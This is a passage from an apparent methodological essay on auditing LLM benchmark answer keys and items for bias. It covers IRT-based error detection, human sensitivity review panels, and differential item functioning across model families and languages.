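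Their method relies on the four-parameter IRT model, in which the item curve can level off below 100%. For each item, they fitted the model twice. In one version the curve has to approach 100% for very able models, and in the other it has to approach 0%. The indicator is

Δℓ = (average log-likelihood with a ceiling of 0) − (average log-likelihood with a ceiling of 1)

A positive value means that more capable models are less likely to give the keyed answer. Land and Bikel flagged the 874 items with positive values. They then had GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models in the panel, read other models' arguments for and against each key and classify the key as correct, wrong or subjective.

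Of the 200 items with the highest values, 95% had wrong keys, excluding those that GPT-5.4 called subjective. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had wrong keys or were subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Much of the signal comes from strong models' answers differing from the key. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models missed them produced a top 200 in which 91.5% had wrong keys, again excluding subjective items.

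GPT-5.4's verdicts are not an independent standard, because a strong model is likely to agree with other strong models. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking, but it could still make the same mistakes as the other models. Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand, and many of the errors they describe are beyond dispute. In one item, a hawk drops its prey from a height of 180 meters, and the respondent must calculate the length of the prey's path. The correct answer is 209.1 meters. When the developers of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, expanded the item to ten options, the key became 198.7 meters. The error then carried over into another benchmark, JudgeBench.

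Other flagged items have no single right answer. One is about the most common way a virus kills a cell. The keyed answer is that the virus triggers the cell's self-destruct program, but bursting the cell is also defensible. In another, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour and "twice the cost" for each hour after that, which could mean that the price doubles every hour or that every later hour costs $30. Such items were more common lower in the ranking, so a very high value is evidence of a plain error.

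It isn't proof of one, however. An invented example shows what the indicator can and can't distinguish. A third of the models are weak, a third average and a third strong. Each percentage is the share of models that give the keyed answer.

| Key | Weak | Average | Strong | Δℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain error | 50% | 30% | 5% | +0.10 |
| Contested, and strong models follow another convention | 50% | 30% | 5% | +0.10 |
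| Contested, and strong models split evenly | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Contested, and strong models follow the key's convention | 50% | 80% | 98% | −0.12 |
| Sound | 50% | 80% | 98% | −0.12 |

A contested answer key can look exactly like an error or a sound key, depending on which convention the strong models learned. If those models split evenly, the item gets a value near zero and nobody reviews it, even though one would expect an even split from a real difference of perspective. Comparing groups of models would be more informative in that case.

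Correct keys can also end up on the list. Six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked, had positive values. Land and Bikel treated these keys as correct and suggest that the stronger models were misled by a plausible wrong option while the weaker ones guessed. They conclude that response data can't distinguish this from a wrong key, and that reviewers can use the list to decide what to read first.

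The audit also needs many models, and their answers have to differ. Among the 100 highest-ranked items, the share with wrong keys was 98% with the full panel, 90% with 29 models and 71% with seven. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items carry no information about ability. On 27 of these, the models' shared answer differed from the key, and Land and Bikel examined each one by hand. On the rest, the shared answer matched the key. Most of those keys are probably sound, but an item whose key favors a view shared by every model in the panel would have been removed with them, and the audit would miss it.

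## Panels that review items for bias

A DIF analysis can't flag an item that every respondent answers the same way, even if its key is one-sided, but someone who reads the item might object to it. Large testing organizations therefore also use sensitivity review panels, groups of people with varied backgrounds who read items for content that could offend a group or put it at a disadvantage. ETS has run such reviews since the 1960s and made them mandatory in 1980, when it issued its first written guidelines. Under the ETS (2022) guidelines, staff must review any material that will go to 50 or more people outside the organization.

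### Who sits on a panel and what they look for

A panel for a large test needs at least five to ten members, according to Camilli's *Test fairness* (2006), a handbook chapter that draws on documents from ETS and ACT. Members should know the subject, so school and college teachers would suit a college entrance exam. They should also differ in race, ethnicity, gender and region, and they generally don't review items they wrote. Camilli wants the test developer to publish how it chose the members and what their backgrounds are.

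Panel members train for half a day to a day. Trainers give them sample items and ask whether each has a problem, which guideline the problem falls under, how to revise the item, and whether the change should be mandatory. The aim is for members to reach a consensus as they work through the samples. Camilli takes this procedure partly from Ramsey's *Sensitivity Review* (1993), a case study of ETS.

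ETS counts a test as fair if it is equally valid for the different groups who take it. Reviewers therefore look for anything unrelated to what the test is supposed to measure that could keep members of a group from showing what they know. For example, an item that asks for the number of meters in 1.8 kilometers requires knowledge of the metric system as well as multiplication. If the test is supposed to measure only multiplication, the item is unfair to any group that knows the metric system less well. The same item would be valid and fair on a test of metric conversion.

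Upsetting topics can also be a barrier. ETS accepts a mathematics item about a car's average speed, even though some test takers will have been in accidents. It rejects an item about the average number of children killed in car accidents each year, unless the test needs that content and has no good substitute. Reviewers also check whether the wording is respectful. Camilli repeats Ramsey's example of a passage that describes "Inuvialuit" as "what the Eskimos of Canada's Arctic prefer to be called". The phrase implies that the outsiders' name is the real one. It probably wouldn't change anyone's answer, so a DIF analysis would probably miss it.

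ETS tells reviewers to apply the guidelines more strictly when an item measures a skill such as reading, because such an item can be about almost any topic. A detailed description of an illness doesn't belong in a school reading test but may be necessary in an exam for doctors. Reviewers should also be stricter when the test takers are young or the results have serious consequences.

ETS acknowledges that reviewers may interpret a guideline differently. When they do, it tells them to follow the interpretation that best supports a few general principles, above all measuring the important parts of the construct and avoiding irrelevant barriers. This rule would settle an argument about the kilometers item once everyone knows what the test is for, but it helps much less when people disagree about the construct itself. On matters of taste, such as whether a school test may mention social dancing,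 the client decides.

### Reviewing items that have DIF

At ACT, a typical fairness review has three stages. Reviewers read the items before a pretest, again when the pretest statistics are available, and once more as part of a complete test form. The review with statistics is a different task from the sensitivity review before it.

| | Sensitivity review | Review of items with DIF |
|---|---|---|
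| Timing | Before anyone takes the items | After a pretest or the real test |
| Items | All of them | Those that the statistics flag |
| Reviewers | Usually a diverse panel from outside | Often testing staff who didn't write the items |
| Main question | Could this item offend a group or put it at an irrelevant disadvantage? | Why do equally able people differ here, and does the cause belong to the construct? |

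Statistics can't answer the last question. *Differential Item Functioning*, a Columbia University guide for health researchers, recommends expert review, focus groups and in-depth interviews instead. In *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews*, Gierl, Rogers and Klinger (1999) used three DIF methods to flag items on Canadian sixth-grade tests in English and French, then studied the content of the flagged items to interpret the differences.

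Sometimes the problem is in the mix of items rather than in any single one. Camilli describes a 1984 study he co-authored that found a larger gap between Black and white students on word problems than on plain computation. A panel could read every word problem and find nothing wrong, but the DIF result is a reason to ask how many word problems a mathematics test should have.

Reviewers who already know that an item has DIF are likely to find some explanation for it, as Draba did, so they should write down their predictions before they see the statistics.

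### How well reviewers spot biased items

Plake (1980), in *A Comparison of a Statistical and Subjective Procedure to Ascertain Item Validity*, found little agreement between the items reviewers picked and those a statistical method picked on an elementary school achievement test. Many test publishers had hoped that reviewers could replace costly statistics, but Plake advised publishers to back up reviewers' choices with statistics.

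One study compared judges' ratings of mathematics items with statistical flags from a three-parameter IRT model. The 24 judges knew the high school curriculum and used a structured rating form. Eight were Black, eight white and eight Hispanic, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The judges agreed with one another significantly on some combined ratings but not on others. The statistical flags for the different ethnic and gender groups didn't agree significantly with one another. An item can be biased against one group and not another, so a judge who marks it as "biased" without naming the group hasn't made a prediction precise enough to check.

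Reviewers did much better in a study by Engelhard and colleagues (1999), *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*. After training, 39 members of a working review committee examined 75 items whose flaws the researchers had already classified. Eight categories of flaw were cultural, such as unfairly favoring males or females, and eight were technical, such as factual errors. Reviewers' accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and they were better at identifying cultural flaws than technical ones.

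If most items lack a given flaw, reviewers can score high percentages without detecting it. For example, if 10 of 75 items favor one sex, a reviewer who never reports that flaw is still right about the other 65, an accuracy of 87%. The share of flawed items that reviewers catch and the share of sound items that they wrongly flag would be more informative. The study also measured whether reviewers recognized the flaws that the researchers had in mind, not whether those flaws changed anyone's answers.

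Scheuneman (1985), in *Exploration of Causes of Bias in Test Items*, tested ideas about what causes bias. She wrote items in pairs, with a suspected feature present in one version and missing or changed in the other, and included them in the Graduate Record Examinations General Test. Randomly equivalent groups of test takers received the different versions. For 10 of her 16 hypotheses, the change affected Black and white test takers differently. This is the best evidence here that people can identify features that matter. But the effects were complicated, which led Scheuneman to suspect that other factors were also involved, and a feature can matter without working the way a reviewer expects.

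Reading an item probably reveals only part of what causes its DIF. Even the language model that Maeda and Lu trained on item wording accounted for at most about a third of the variation in DIF.

### What low agreement means

Agreement between a panel and a DIF analysis needs a correction for chance. Suppose each flags 10 of 100 items, and three items are on both lists. They agree on 86 items, because there are also 83 that neither flagged. But two random lists of 10 would agree on 82 items on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, takes this into account:

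κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

So 86% agreement can be quite poor. But even a perfect panel would not reach a kappa of 1. Suppose five of 100 items have DIF. A DIF analysis detects four of them and, using a 5% significance test, also flags about five sound items by chance. A panel that picked the right five items would match only four of the analysis's nine flags, and kappa would be about 0.54.

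The two procedures also have partly different aims. A sensitivity panel should object to the Inuvialuit passage even if everyone answers its questions equally well. Camilli points out that quantitative analyses rarely detect offensive or culturally insensitive items. A panel should not object to a geometry item merely because one group is weaker in geometry.

Low agreement is therefore not evidence that the panel's objections are mistaken. But it is a strong reason not to use a panel to predict which items a group will find harder, the use that Plake tested. A publisher that skips either procedure will miss problems that only that procedure would have found.

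### Objections to panels

The results can depend on who is on the panel. Engelhard and colleagues found statistically significant differences in accuracy between reviewers, even after training. Written criteria and a record of each decision let outsiders check the reviewers' judgments, though those judgments remain subjective. A single reviewer offers less protection than a panel, as when a federal judge went through IQ test questions himself in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon* (1980).

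Another complaint is that panels remove legitimate content because somebody might dislike it. ETS warns that excessive zeal can reduce validity, and notes that a determined reviewer could object to a picture of a mother and child because it might upset orphans. It adds that people read to learn new things, so a reading test restricted to familiar topics would be a poor test of reading. Camilli answers the charge of "political correctness" by arguing that avoiding irrelevant difficulty, including distracting or offensive language, is a normal professional standard. He also argues that public scrutiny helps prevent reviews that are too zealous or too lax.

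Camilli's reply justifies having a review but doesn't show that panels usually stop rejecting items at the right point. A later DIF analysis may catch a bad item that a panel lets through, but no one takes a rejected item, so there are no data to reveal that rejecting it was a mistake. If panels kept a list of rejected items, with reasons, other experts could at least look for topics that have disappeared from the test.

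The hardest objection to answer is that one reviewer can't speak for a whole group. Camilli discusses research on "social addresses", a term sociologists and psychologists use for labels such as race or religion that place people in groups without explaining how they came to think or perform as they do. People who share a label may differ more from one another than the groups differ on average. ETS adds that Black women may experience test material differently from both Black men and white women.

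A panel can still be useful despite this limitation if it treats each objection as a hypothesis. One reviewer's report that a phrase is unfamiliar is a reason to ask more people before concluding that others in the reviewer's group don't know it. The panel should also recruit people with experience relevant to the item. A doctor who trained in Japan can explain what Japanese medical students learn, which a person of Japanese descent who trained in Ohio may not know.

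### Items written by AI, and AI reviewers

Language models can now write test items in large numbers, but the items still need review. NCIEA (2026), a US nonprofit that advises on educational testing, lists factual errors and bias among the risks and calls for rigorous review by human experts.

People review both the human-written and the AI-written content of the Duolingo English Test for fairness. In results published in 2023, the two kinds showed similar amounts of DIF overall, though the amounts varied for certain groups of test takers. The reviewers had evidently not removed all the DIF from either kind. But every item compared had passed a review, so the results don't show how much worse the test would have been without one. Some of the remaining DIF may also come from skills that an English test should measure.

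A cheaper option is to have language models stand in for people from different groups. *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, a conference paper from April 2026, tried this with a depression questionnaire. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered as people with different demographic profiles. Their answers showed DIF between genders, but not in the same pattern as human answers. Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are old by now, but until someone shows that they do, simulated answers are a poor substitute for a panel.

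That experiment tested models as respondents. The closest test of a model as a reviewer is Land and Bikel's audit, in which GPT-5.4 was useful for finding plain errors in answer keys. The model is less suited to finding keys that follow a convention it has also learned.

### Panels for benchmark keys

A conventional sensitivity panel would need a different procedure to review benchmark answer keys. The ETS guidelines mainly concern obstacles that keep people from reaching the keyed answer, but a review of the key must check whether that answer is correct. Reviewers may also need more help with this task, since factual errors were among the technical flaws that Engelhard and colleagues' reviewers found harder to identify.

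The most useful change would be to have reviewers answer each item before they see the key. Someone who has read that the first-choice treatment is bed rest can easily think of reasons for it and may no longer know what they would have answered. Independent answers also provide data on whether groups differ. Suppose ten doctors from each of two medical traditions answer an item, and nine from one tradition but only two from the other choose the keyed treatment. If the eleven keyed answers were spread at random among the twenty doctors, a split that uneven would occur about once in 180 tries. A benchmark with 1,000 items could produce a few such splits by chance, so the panel should ask more doctors about those items.

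Developers should choose reviewers who know the perspectives that could affect the answers. These might be national schools of medicine for a medical benchmark, or religious and philosophical traditions for a moral one. A generally diverse panel can still miss a skewed answer key if only one member knows the perspective it neglects. If each reviewer with that knowledge has a 40% chance of noticing the problem, a panel with one such reviewer will catch it 40% of the time, while a panel with five working independently will catch it 92% of the time.

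Each perspective may also need its own written criteria. The ETS manual for international fairness reviews, for example, combines universal principles with locally developed guidelines.

After answering, reviewers would see the key and either accept it or choose one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Typical answers before seeing the key | Evidence the reviewer must give |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Most reviewers from every perspective reject the keyed answer | A calculation or source that settles the matter |
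| Contested | Competent reviewers from different perspectives give different answers | A serious authority for each answer, such as two national treatment guidelines |
| True but unpopular | Reviewers from one perspective often reject the keyed answer | Strong evidence for the key that doesn't depend on sharing a perspective |

Without the third verdict, a panel would remove anything controversial, including items such as the one on human evolution. Reviewers could also say which answer specialists in the field would give, separately from their own beliefs.

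A disputed answer key can still be fair if it is justified by the construct, meaning what the benchmark is intended to measure. The developer therefore has to state the construct before the panel meets, or each reviewer will judge the items against a different one.

Reviewers who hold the majority view may be tempted to call it "true" and every alternative "unpopular". The evidence requirement limits this, since there is strong evidence for human evolution but no comparable evidence can show that moving a healthy parent into a care home is wrong. If the panel still can't agree, the developer should publish how the reviewers split and each side's reasons, because with a majority vote the answer key would depend on who was on the panel.

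## Comparing model families and language versions

A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis needs answers from many respondents, and on a benchmark those are usually language models. Exam candidates are separate people whose abilities roughly follow a bell curve. Models are fewer, many are slightly modified copies of others, and two models with the same score may be good at different things. Research on how these differences affect DIF analysis is recent. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that gives psychological tests to models, noted that discussions of DIF mostly concerned the use of models to test people.

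### Models as respondents

The Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked models anyone can download, is a large source of respondents. Paquin and Jain took 1,000 models from it, with their answers to all 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set, for *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026). Only 869 were distinct, and these came in just 50 combinations of family and size. Much of the variety on such a leaderboard comes from fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model a little further and uploads the result under a new name.

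Paquin and Jain consider this harmless for estimating how hard an item is. It does matter for a DIF test, which treats every respondent as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the 1,000 models form 50 clusters of 20 relatives, and relatives' answers to an item correlate at 0.5 even after matching on ability. The variance of a group's average is then larger than it would be for independent respondents by a factor of

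1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5

The 1,000 models therefore provide about as much information as 95 independent ones. Software that ignores the clusters will report standard errors about a third of the correct size and flag many unbiased items as biased.

Including related models also makes results look more repeatable than they are. Paquin and Jain randomly split their models into two sets of 500, and the item difficulties from the two sets correlated at 0.992. But each set probably contained fine-tuned versions of the same base models, which would account for some of this agreement.

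An item's discrimination, the steepness of its IRT curve, is harder to estimate than its difficulty. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted IRT curves for eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They split the models into random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and fitted the same items again in the other. The items kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and 38% on HarmBench, a similar set.

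This happens because, in a small sample, an item may perfectly separate the stronger models from the weaker ones. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the estimate of its steepness grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues added priors, which pull extreme estimates toward typical values, and the figures rose to 68% and 76%. An analyst looking for non-uniform DIF compares discrimination between groups, so without priors even two random halves of the same set of models could seem to differ. Priors reduce these false alarms, but they can hide a real difference by pulling both groups' estimates toward the same value.

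Another problem is that standard IRT software often assumes ability is normally distributed. In *Messier* (2026), a collection of results on agent tasks, estimated model ability had a skewness of −0.98, meaning a long tail of weak models. A leaderboard may also have a cluster of small models and a cluster of large ones with few in between. If all the models are near θ = −1.5 or θ = 1.5, the data provide only two points on each item's curve. A two-parameter curve can pass through any two points as long as the second is higher, so the fit would look perfect even if the true curve leveled off at 60%, as it might for a one-sided key.

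Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much these departures matter. They simulated answers under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four estimation methods from recent benchmark studies. Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods still ran, but could give unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

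The choice of fitting method can greatly affect results even with real data. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard used two methods to fit the answers of about 100 AI models. The methods' difficulty estimates correlated at 0.93 on average in the one-parameter model, but their discrimination estimates in the two-parameter model correlated at only 0.13, because one method had pushed them toward zero.

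Most of these analyses also assume that a single ability accounts for the answers. This is nearly true for MMLU at a coarse level, where Paquin and Jain estimated a correlation of 0.965 between ability in science and mathematics subjects and ability in the rest. But they calculate that the 50 best models by overall score would exclude about 22% of the 50 best for science and mathematics.

The assumption fails badly for safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more of HarmBench's harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. If an analyst combined the two benchmarks and matched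 models on total score, the HarmBench items would appear to favor a cautious family and the OR-Bench-Hard items a permissive one. Shealy and Stout described this effect of a second trait, which would appear even if every answer key were correct.

On agent benchmarks, it isn't obvious what to count as the respondent. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab treats each combination of a model and its scaffold as one respondent. The scaffold is the software that lets the model search, use tools and recover from errors. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, has results for 134 such combinations. If one family's models usually run in a particular scaffold, that scaffold may cause any DIF between that family and the others.

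### DIF between five model families

Zheng and Yang dealt with several of these problems in their study of near-tied rankings. They used existing records of right and wrong answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark, and compared five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, and Mistral (including the related Mixtral models). They studied MMLU, MMLU-Pro, and three other benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a collection of reasoning tasks. In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and in WinoGrande, they choose which of two nouns fits a blank.

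For item i and a model from family f, their equation is

log odds of a correct answer = ability term + b_i + δ_if

Here b_i is the item's easiness, and δ_if is the residual family effect: how much easier the item is for family f than for the average family once ability is accounted for. The five effects for an item add up to zero. The item's DIF is the gap between the most and least favored families:

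D_i = largest δ_if − smallest δ_if

An item with effects of 0.6 for Qwen, −0.4 for Llama, −0.2 for Gemma and 0 for the other two has a D of 1.0 logits.

The ability term has many dimensions instead of a single θ. Zheng and Yang chose how many by testing how well versions with different numbers of dimensions predicted held-out answers, without using the family labels. WinoGrande needed 8 dimensions, while MMLU and BBH needed 128. MMLU probably doesn't test 128 distinct skills, so some of the dimensions may describe quirks that related models share.

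They then split the models into two halves, keeping all models from the same owner (the account that uploaded them) in the same half. Using the models in one half, they chose the 50% of items with the smallest D within each subject and difficulty level. They scored the models in the other half on those items, weighting the items so that each subject and difficulty level counted as much as in the full benchmark, and then swapped the halves. As a control, they drew 1,000 random sets of items with the same size and composition.

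The full and low-DIF rankings were similar, with a Kendall's τ (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) between .900 and .948. The table shows the reversals for each benchmark among near-tied pairs, meaning two models from different families and owners that scored within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items | Excess (points) | Excess with a different ability adjustment (points) |
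|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

The main analysis approximates the ability term with a quick matrix calculation. Zheng and Yang fitted a multidimensional IRT model directly for the last column. The four positive results remained statistically significant, but those for BBH and MMLU fell by more than half. So the effect is real in these data, but its size depends heavily on how the analyst adjusts for ability.

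Some of the excess is unrelated to differences between families. Near-tied models from the same family also changed places about 10 percentage points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones, in all four benchmarks with an excess. For models from different families, the excess was another 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. Choosing low-DIF items apparently also changes the mix of abilities that the benchmark tests. Zheng and Yang tried to hold that mix constant by pairing each low-DIF item with another item of nearly the same difficulty and ability profile. Under a strict matching criterion, they found only one such pair in all of MMLU, so their data can't fully separate family DIF from differences in ability.

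No family gained consistently from the switch to low-DIF items. Gemma models gained 2.0 points on MMLU but lost 0.5 points on HellaSwag. This is some evidence against the idea that answer keys in general favor one developer's models.

The DIF of individual items was more than noise. Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in the two halves, and the estimates correlated at .31 to .59, depending on the benchmark. Of the fifth of items with the most DIF in one half, 32% to 39% were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Among items in the top fifth in both halves, the same family had the advantage both times for 44% to 73%.

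Splitting by owner doesn't make the halves fully independent, however, because two owners can each upload a fine-tuned version of the same Llama model, and the two versions may end up in different halves. The replication shows that the item effects aren't specific to particular uploaders, but not that they would reappear if Meta trained a new Llama from scratch.

To find out what the high-DIF items had in common, Zheng and Yang chose 50 per benchmark that had high DIF in both halves, and matched each with a lower-DIF item of similar subject and difficulty. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labeled the 500 questions for ten features, including symbolic reasoning, factual knowledge and negation, without being told which items had high DIF. A feature counted as an explanation only if both models' labels showed a statistically significant difference of at least eight percentage points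 between the high-DIF and lower-DIF items, in the same direction, and showed that direction in at least three benchmarks.

None of the ten passed. The largest difference was in questions about space or time, which one annotator found 9.6 points less common among the high-DIF items. The other annotator put the difference at 0.8 points.

This audit was very unlikely to find answer keys that favor one perspective. None of the ten features concerns culture, values or viewpoint, and the annotators saw the questions but not the keys. Such keys may also be too rare to reach the eight-point threshold. If 5% of the high-DIF items and 1% of the others had one, the difference would be only four points.

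### DIF between language versions

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard kept the models the same and changed the language of the questions. They gave 102 models MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages, and gave 103 models a part of Global MMLU with 400 questions in each of seven languages. All were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so they were far weaker than the best models of 2026.

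For each language, Dhar and colleagues estimated every item's difficulty with the one-parameter IRT model. They linked each language's scale to the English one through anchor items, then tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English, with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items had significant DIF, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. For Global MMLU, the average was 31.8%.

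| Language (Global MMLU) | Tested items with DIF relative to English | Average shift in difficulty (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.0% | 1.05 |
| French | 22.4% | 1.12 |
| German | 25.3% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26.1% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 26.6% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69.1% | 2.67 |

Swahili has a large effect on the average. Without it, the figure for Global MMLU would be 24.3%.

The shifts in difficulty, ignoring their direction, averaged 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. For comparison, the ETS boundary for category C corresponds to about 0.64 logits. Dhar and colleagues translate the shifts into a change of roughly 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer, or 38 points for the flagged items alone.

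Those averages include sampling error, because a random error in either direction counts as a shift. With 100 independent models of equal ability, the standard error of an item's difficulty is 0.20 logits if half answer it correctly and 0.46 if 95% do. Noisier estimates would help explain why Global MMLU has larger average shifts than MGSM but fewer statistically significant ones.

The choice of anchors is the weakest part of the analysis. Dhar and colleagues ranked the items by difficulty within each language and used the quarter whose ranks varied least across languages as anchors. For MGSM that was 63 items, which left 187 to test. The percentages of flagged items therefore leave out the most stable items. If no anchor has DIF, the flagged share falls to about 36% of all 250 MGSM items and about 24% of all Global MMLU items.

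A more serious problem is that an item can keep its rank when translation makes it harder, if the other items become harder too. Suppose awkward translation makes 80% of the items one logit harder in Swahili and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The 80% keep their relative order, while the unchanged 20% drop in the difficulty ranking. If the anchors come from the 80%, the analysis will make the models look one logit less able in Swahili and the 20% look one logit too easy. Purification fails in the same way when most items are biased. If only a minority of items change, or the changes cancel out, choosing anchors by stability does little harm.

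Dhar and colleagues write that anchoring avoids the assumption of equal ability that would otherwise block a formal DIF test. In their appendix, they are more cautious and call matching on ability "ill-defined" here, because the language itself affects how well models perform. Their caution is justified, since a model's worse performance in Swahili partly reflects its weaker Swahili, and whether that is part of the ability being measured depends on the benchmark's purpose.

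The high DIF rate for MGSM is the most informative result for anyone looking for skewed answer keys. The answer to a school arithmetic problem doesn't depend on anyone's perspective, yet items in MGSM showed DIF more often than items in Global MMLU. Within Global MMLU, the rate was 45.1% in science and mathematics and 23.5% in the humanities, where cultural conventions should matter more. Some of that gap may come from differences in precision between subjects. Still, translation quality and the models' uneven command of languages are more likely causes of most of this DIF than the perspective behind the keys.

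A skewed key may produce no DIF between languages. If a model learned an American convention and follows it in every language, an item with an American key is equally easy in all of them. DIF appears only if the model's answer changes with the language, for example if it calls the street-level floor the first floor in English but gives the equivalent of "ground floor" in German. Dhar and colleagues tested only differences in difficulty, because discrimination was too unstable across languages to link. They could therefore have missed a key that mainly lowers the scores of the most capable models.

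### Looking for patterns without preset groups

An analyst who compares families or languages has to choose the groups in advance. If the relevant split is between, say, models fine-tuned on medical texts and all others, neither comparison is likely to find it. A latent space item response model starts without groups and places every model and every item on a map. For model m and item i,

log odds of a correct answer = θ_m + β_i − distance between m and i

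where θ_m is the model's overall performance and β_i is the item's easiness. Suppose θ_m + β_i = 1.5. The chance of a correct answer is 73% if the model and the item are 0.5 apart on the map, and 38% if they are 2 apart. The software chooses the positions that best fit the answers, so items on which the same models do unexpectedly well end up close together.

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted such a map to the answers of 1,348 models on 5,761 BBH items. Items often lay close to others with the same correct answer. In one BBH task, models must decide whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point. The 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 "Yes" items another.

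On a logic task called Web of Lies, the model BgGPT got all 122 "Yes" items right and all 128 "No" items wrong, scoring 49%. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse and scored 51%. BgGPT evidently answered "Yes" to every question, and Hebrew-Gemma answered "No."

Part of the pattern comes from the scoring method. Some evaluations compare the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters, such as A or B, and others compare the probabilities of the full option texts. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues gave 17 models the same prompts from four benchmarks and scored them both ways. Items clustered by correct answer slightly more when scored by letter, by 0.06 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete clustering.

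An answer habit of this kind could easily be mistaken for a difference in values. On a benchmark of moral judgments with the keys "wrong" and "not wrong", a model that tends to answer "wrong" whatever the question will look morally strict. If the habit is common in one family, items keyed "wrong" will show DIF in that family's favor and the others will show DIF against it. Before attributing such a result to values, the analyst should check whether the direction of the DIF follows the keyed answer.

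Luo and colleagues estimated the size of these habits by adding a term for how well each model does on items with each correct answer. A Phi model and a DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761. Leaving the answer term out of the scores moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. The median change across all models was 61 places.

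Adjusting for letter habits doesn't necessarily make a ranking more accurate. In the 17-model test, Luo and colleagues compared the rankings from letter scoring with the ranking from full-text scoring. The correlation was 0.98 before they adjusted for letter habits and 0.88 afterwards, apparently because the adjustment removed some real ability along with the habits.

The map might still help in a search for skewed keys. If dozens of items follow a convention that some models don't share, those items should lie near one another, even if the analyst never thought of that convention. A single skewed key would not form a region, though. The map also doesn't label its regions, so someone has to read the items in each and work out what they have in common.

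### What family DIF can say about a key

Suppose a medical item's answer key follows American guidelines, and among equally able models, 95% of family A and 60% of family B give the keyed answer. The 35-point gap would be easy to detect in any reasonably large sample. But the same gap could arise if the key were sound and family B were poor at reading dosage tables, or if family A had seen the benchmark's answers during training.

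The wrong answers could help decide between these explanations, especially if nearly all of family B's are the option that another country's guidelines recommend. Neither the analysis by Zheng and Yang nor the BBH map by Luo and colleagues could include this check, because the records they used show only whether each answer was right. Saving the chosen option would take benchmark developers almost no extra work.

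A model's family name is also a poor guide to its perspective. The DeepSeek model in the study by Luo and colleagues is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model. Zheng and Yang sort models by name, so they would count it as a Llama. If training on R1's output makes its answers differ from those of other Llama models, the difference adds to the variation within the Llama family and makes a contrast with the Chinese Qwen family harder to detect.

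Careful adjustment for ability can also hide a skewed set of answer keys. Suppose 300 MMLU items follow a convention that Qwen models tend not to share. Because models' answers to those items would be correlated, one of the 128 dimensions in Zheng and Yang's ability term could represent agreement with the convention. The analysis would then compare Qwen models with other models that agree with the convention equally often, and much of the DIF would disappear. Their method is therefore better suited to finding isolated odd items than to finding a convention shared by many items. Using a single θ would make the 300 items more visible, along with every ordinary difference in skill between the families.

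The most serious limitation is that a convention shared by every family produces no DIF. The five families may share such conventions, because their developers probably drew on much of the same public web text, and many developers train their models partly on the output of other companies' models. Adding 50 more families that learned from the same text would not help. To detect an answer key that follows a shared convention, the analyst needs respondents who learned a different convention and would answer according to it.

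## Comparing people with chatbots and people with each other

The obvious place to find respondents who learned a different convention from the models is among people.

### Asking people who learned another convention

Suppose a developer suspects that some answer keys in a medical benchmark follow one country's practice. Two groups of doctors, one trained in that country and one trained in another, answer the suspected items mixed with undisputed ones, such as anatomy questions and dose calculations. The analyst matches doctors across the two groups by their scores on the undisputed items, then compares how often each group chooses each option on a suspected item.

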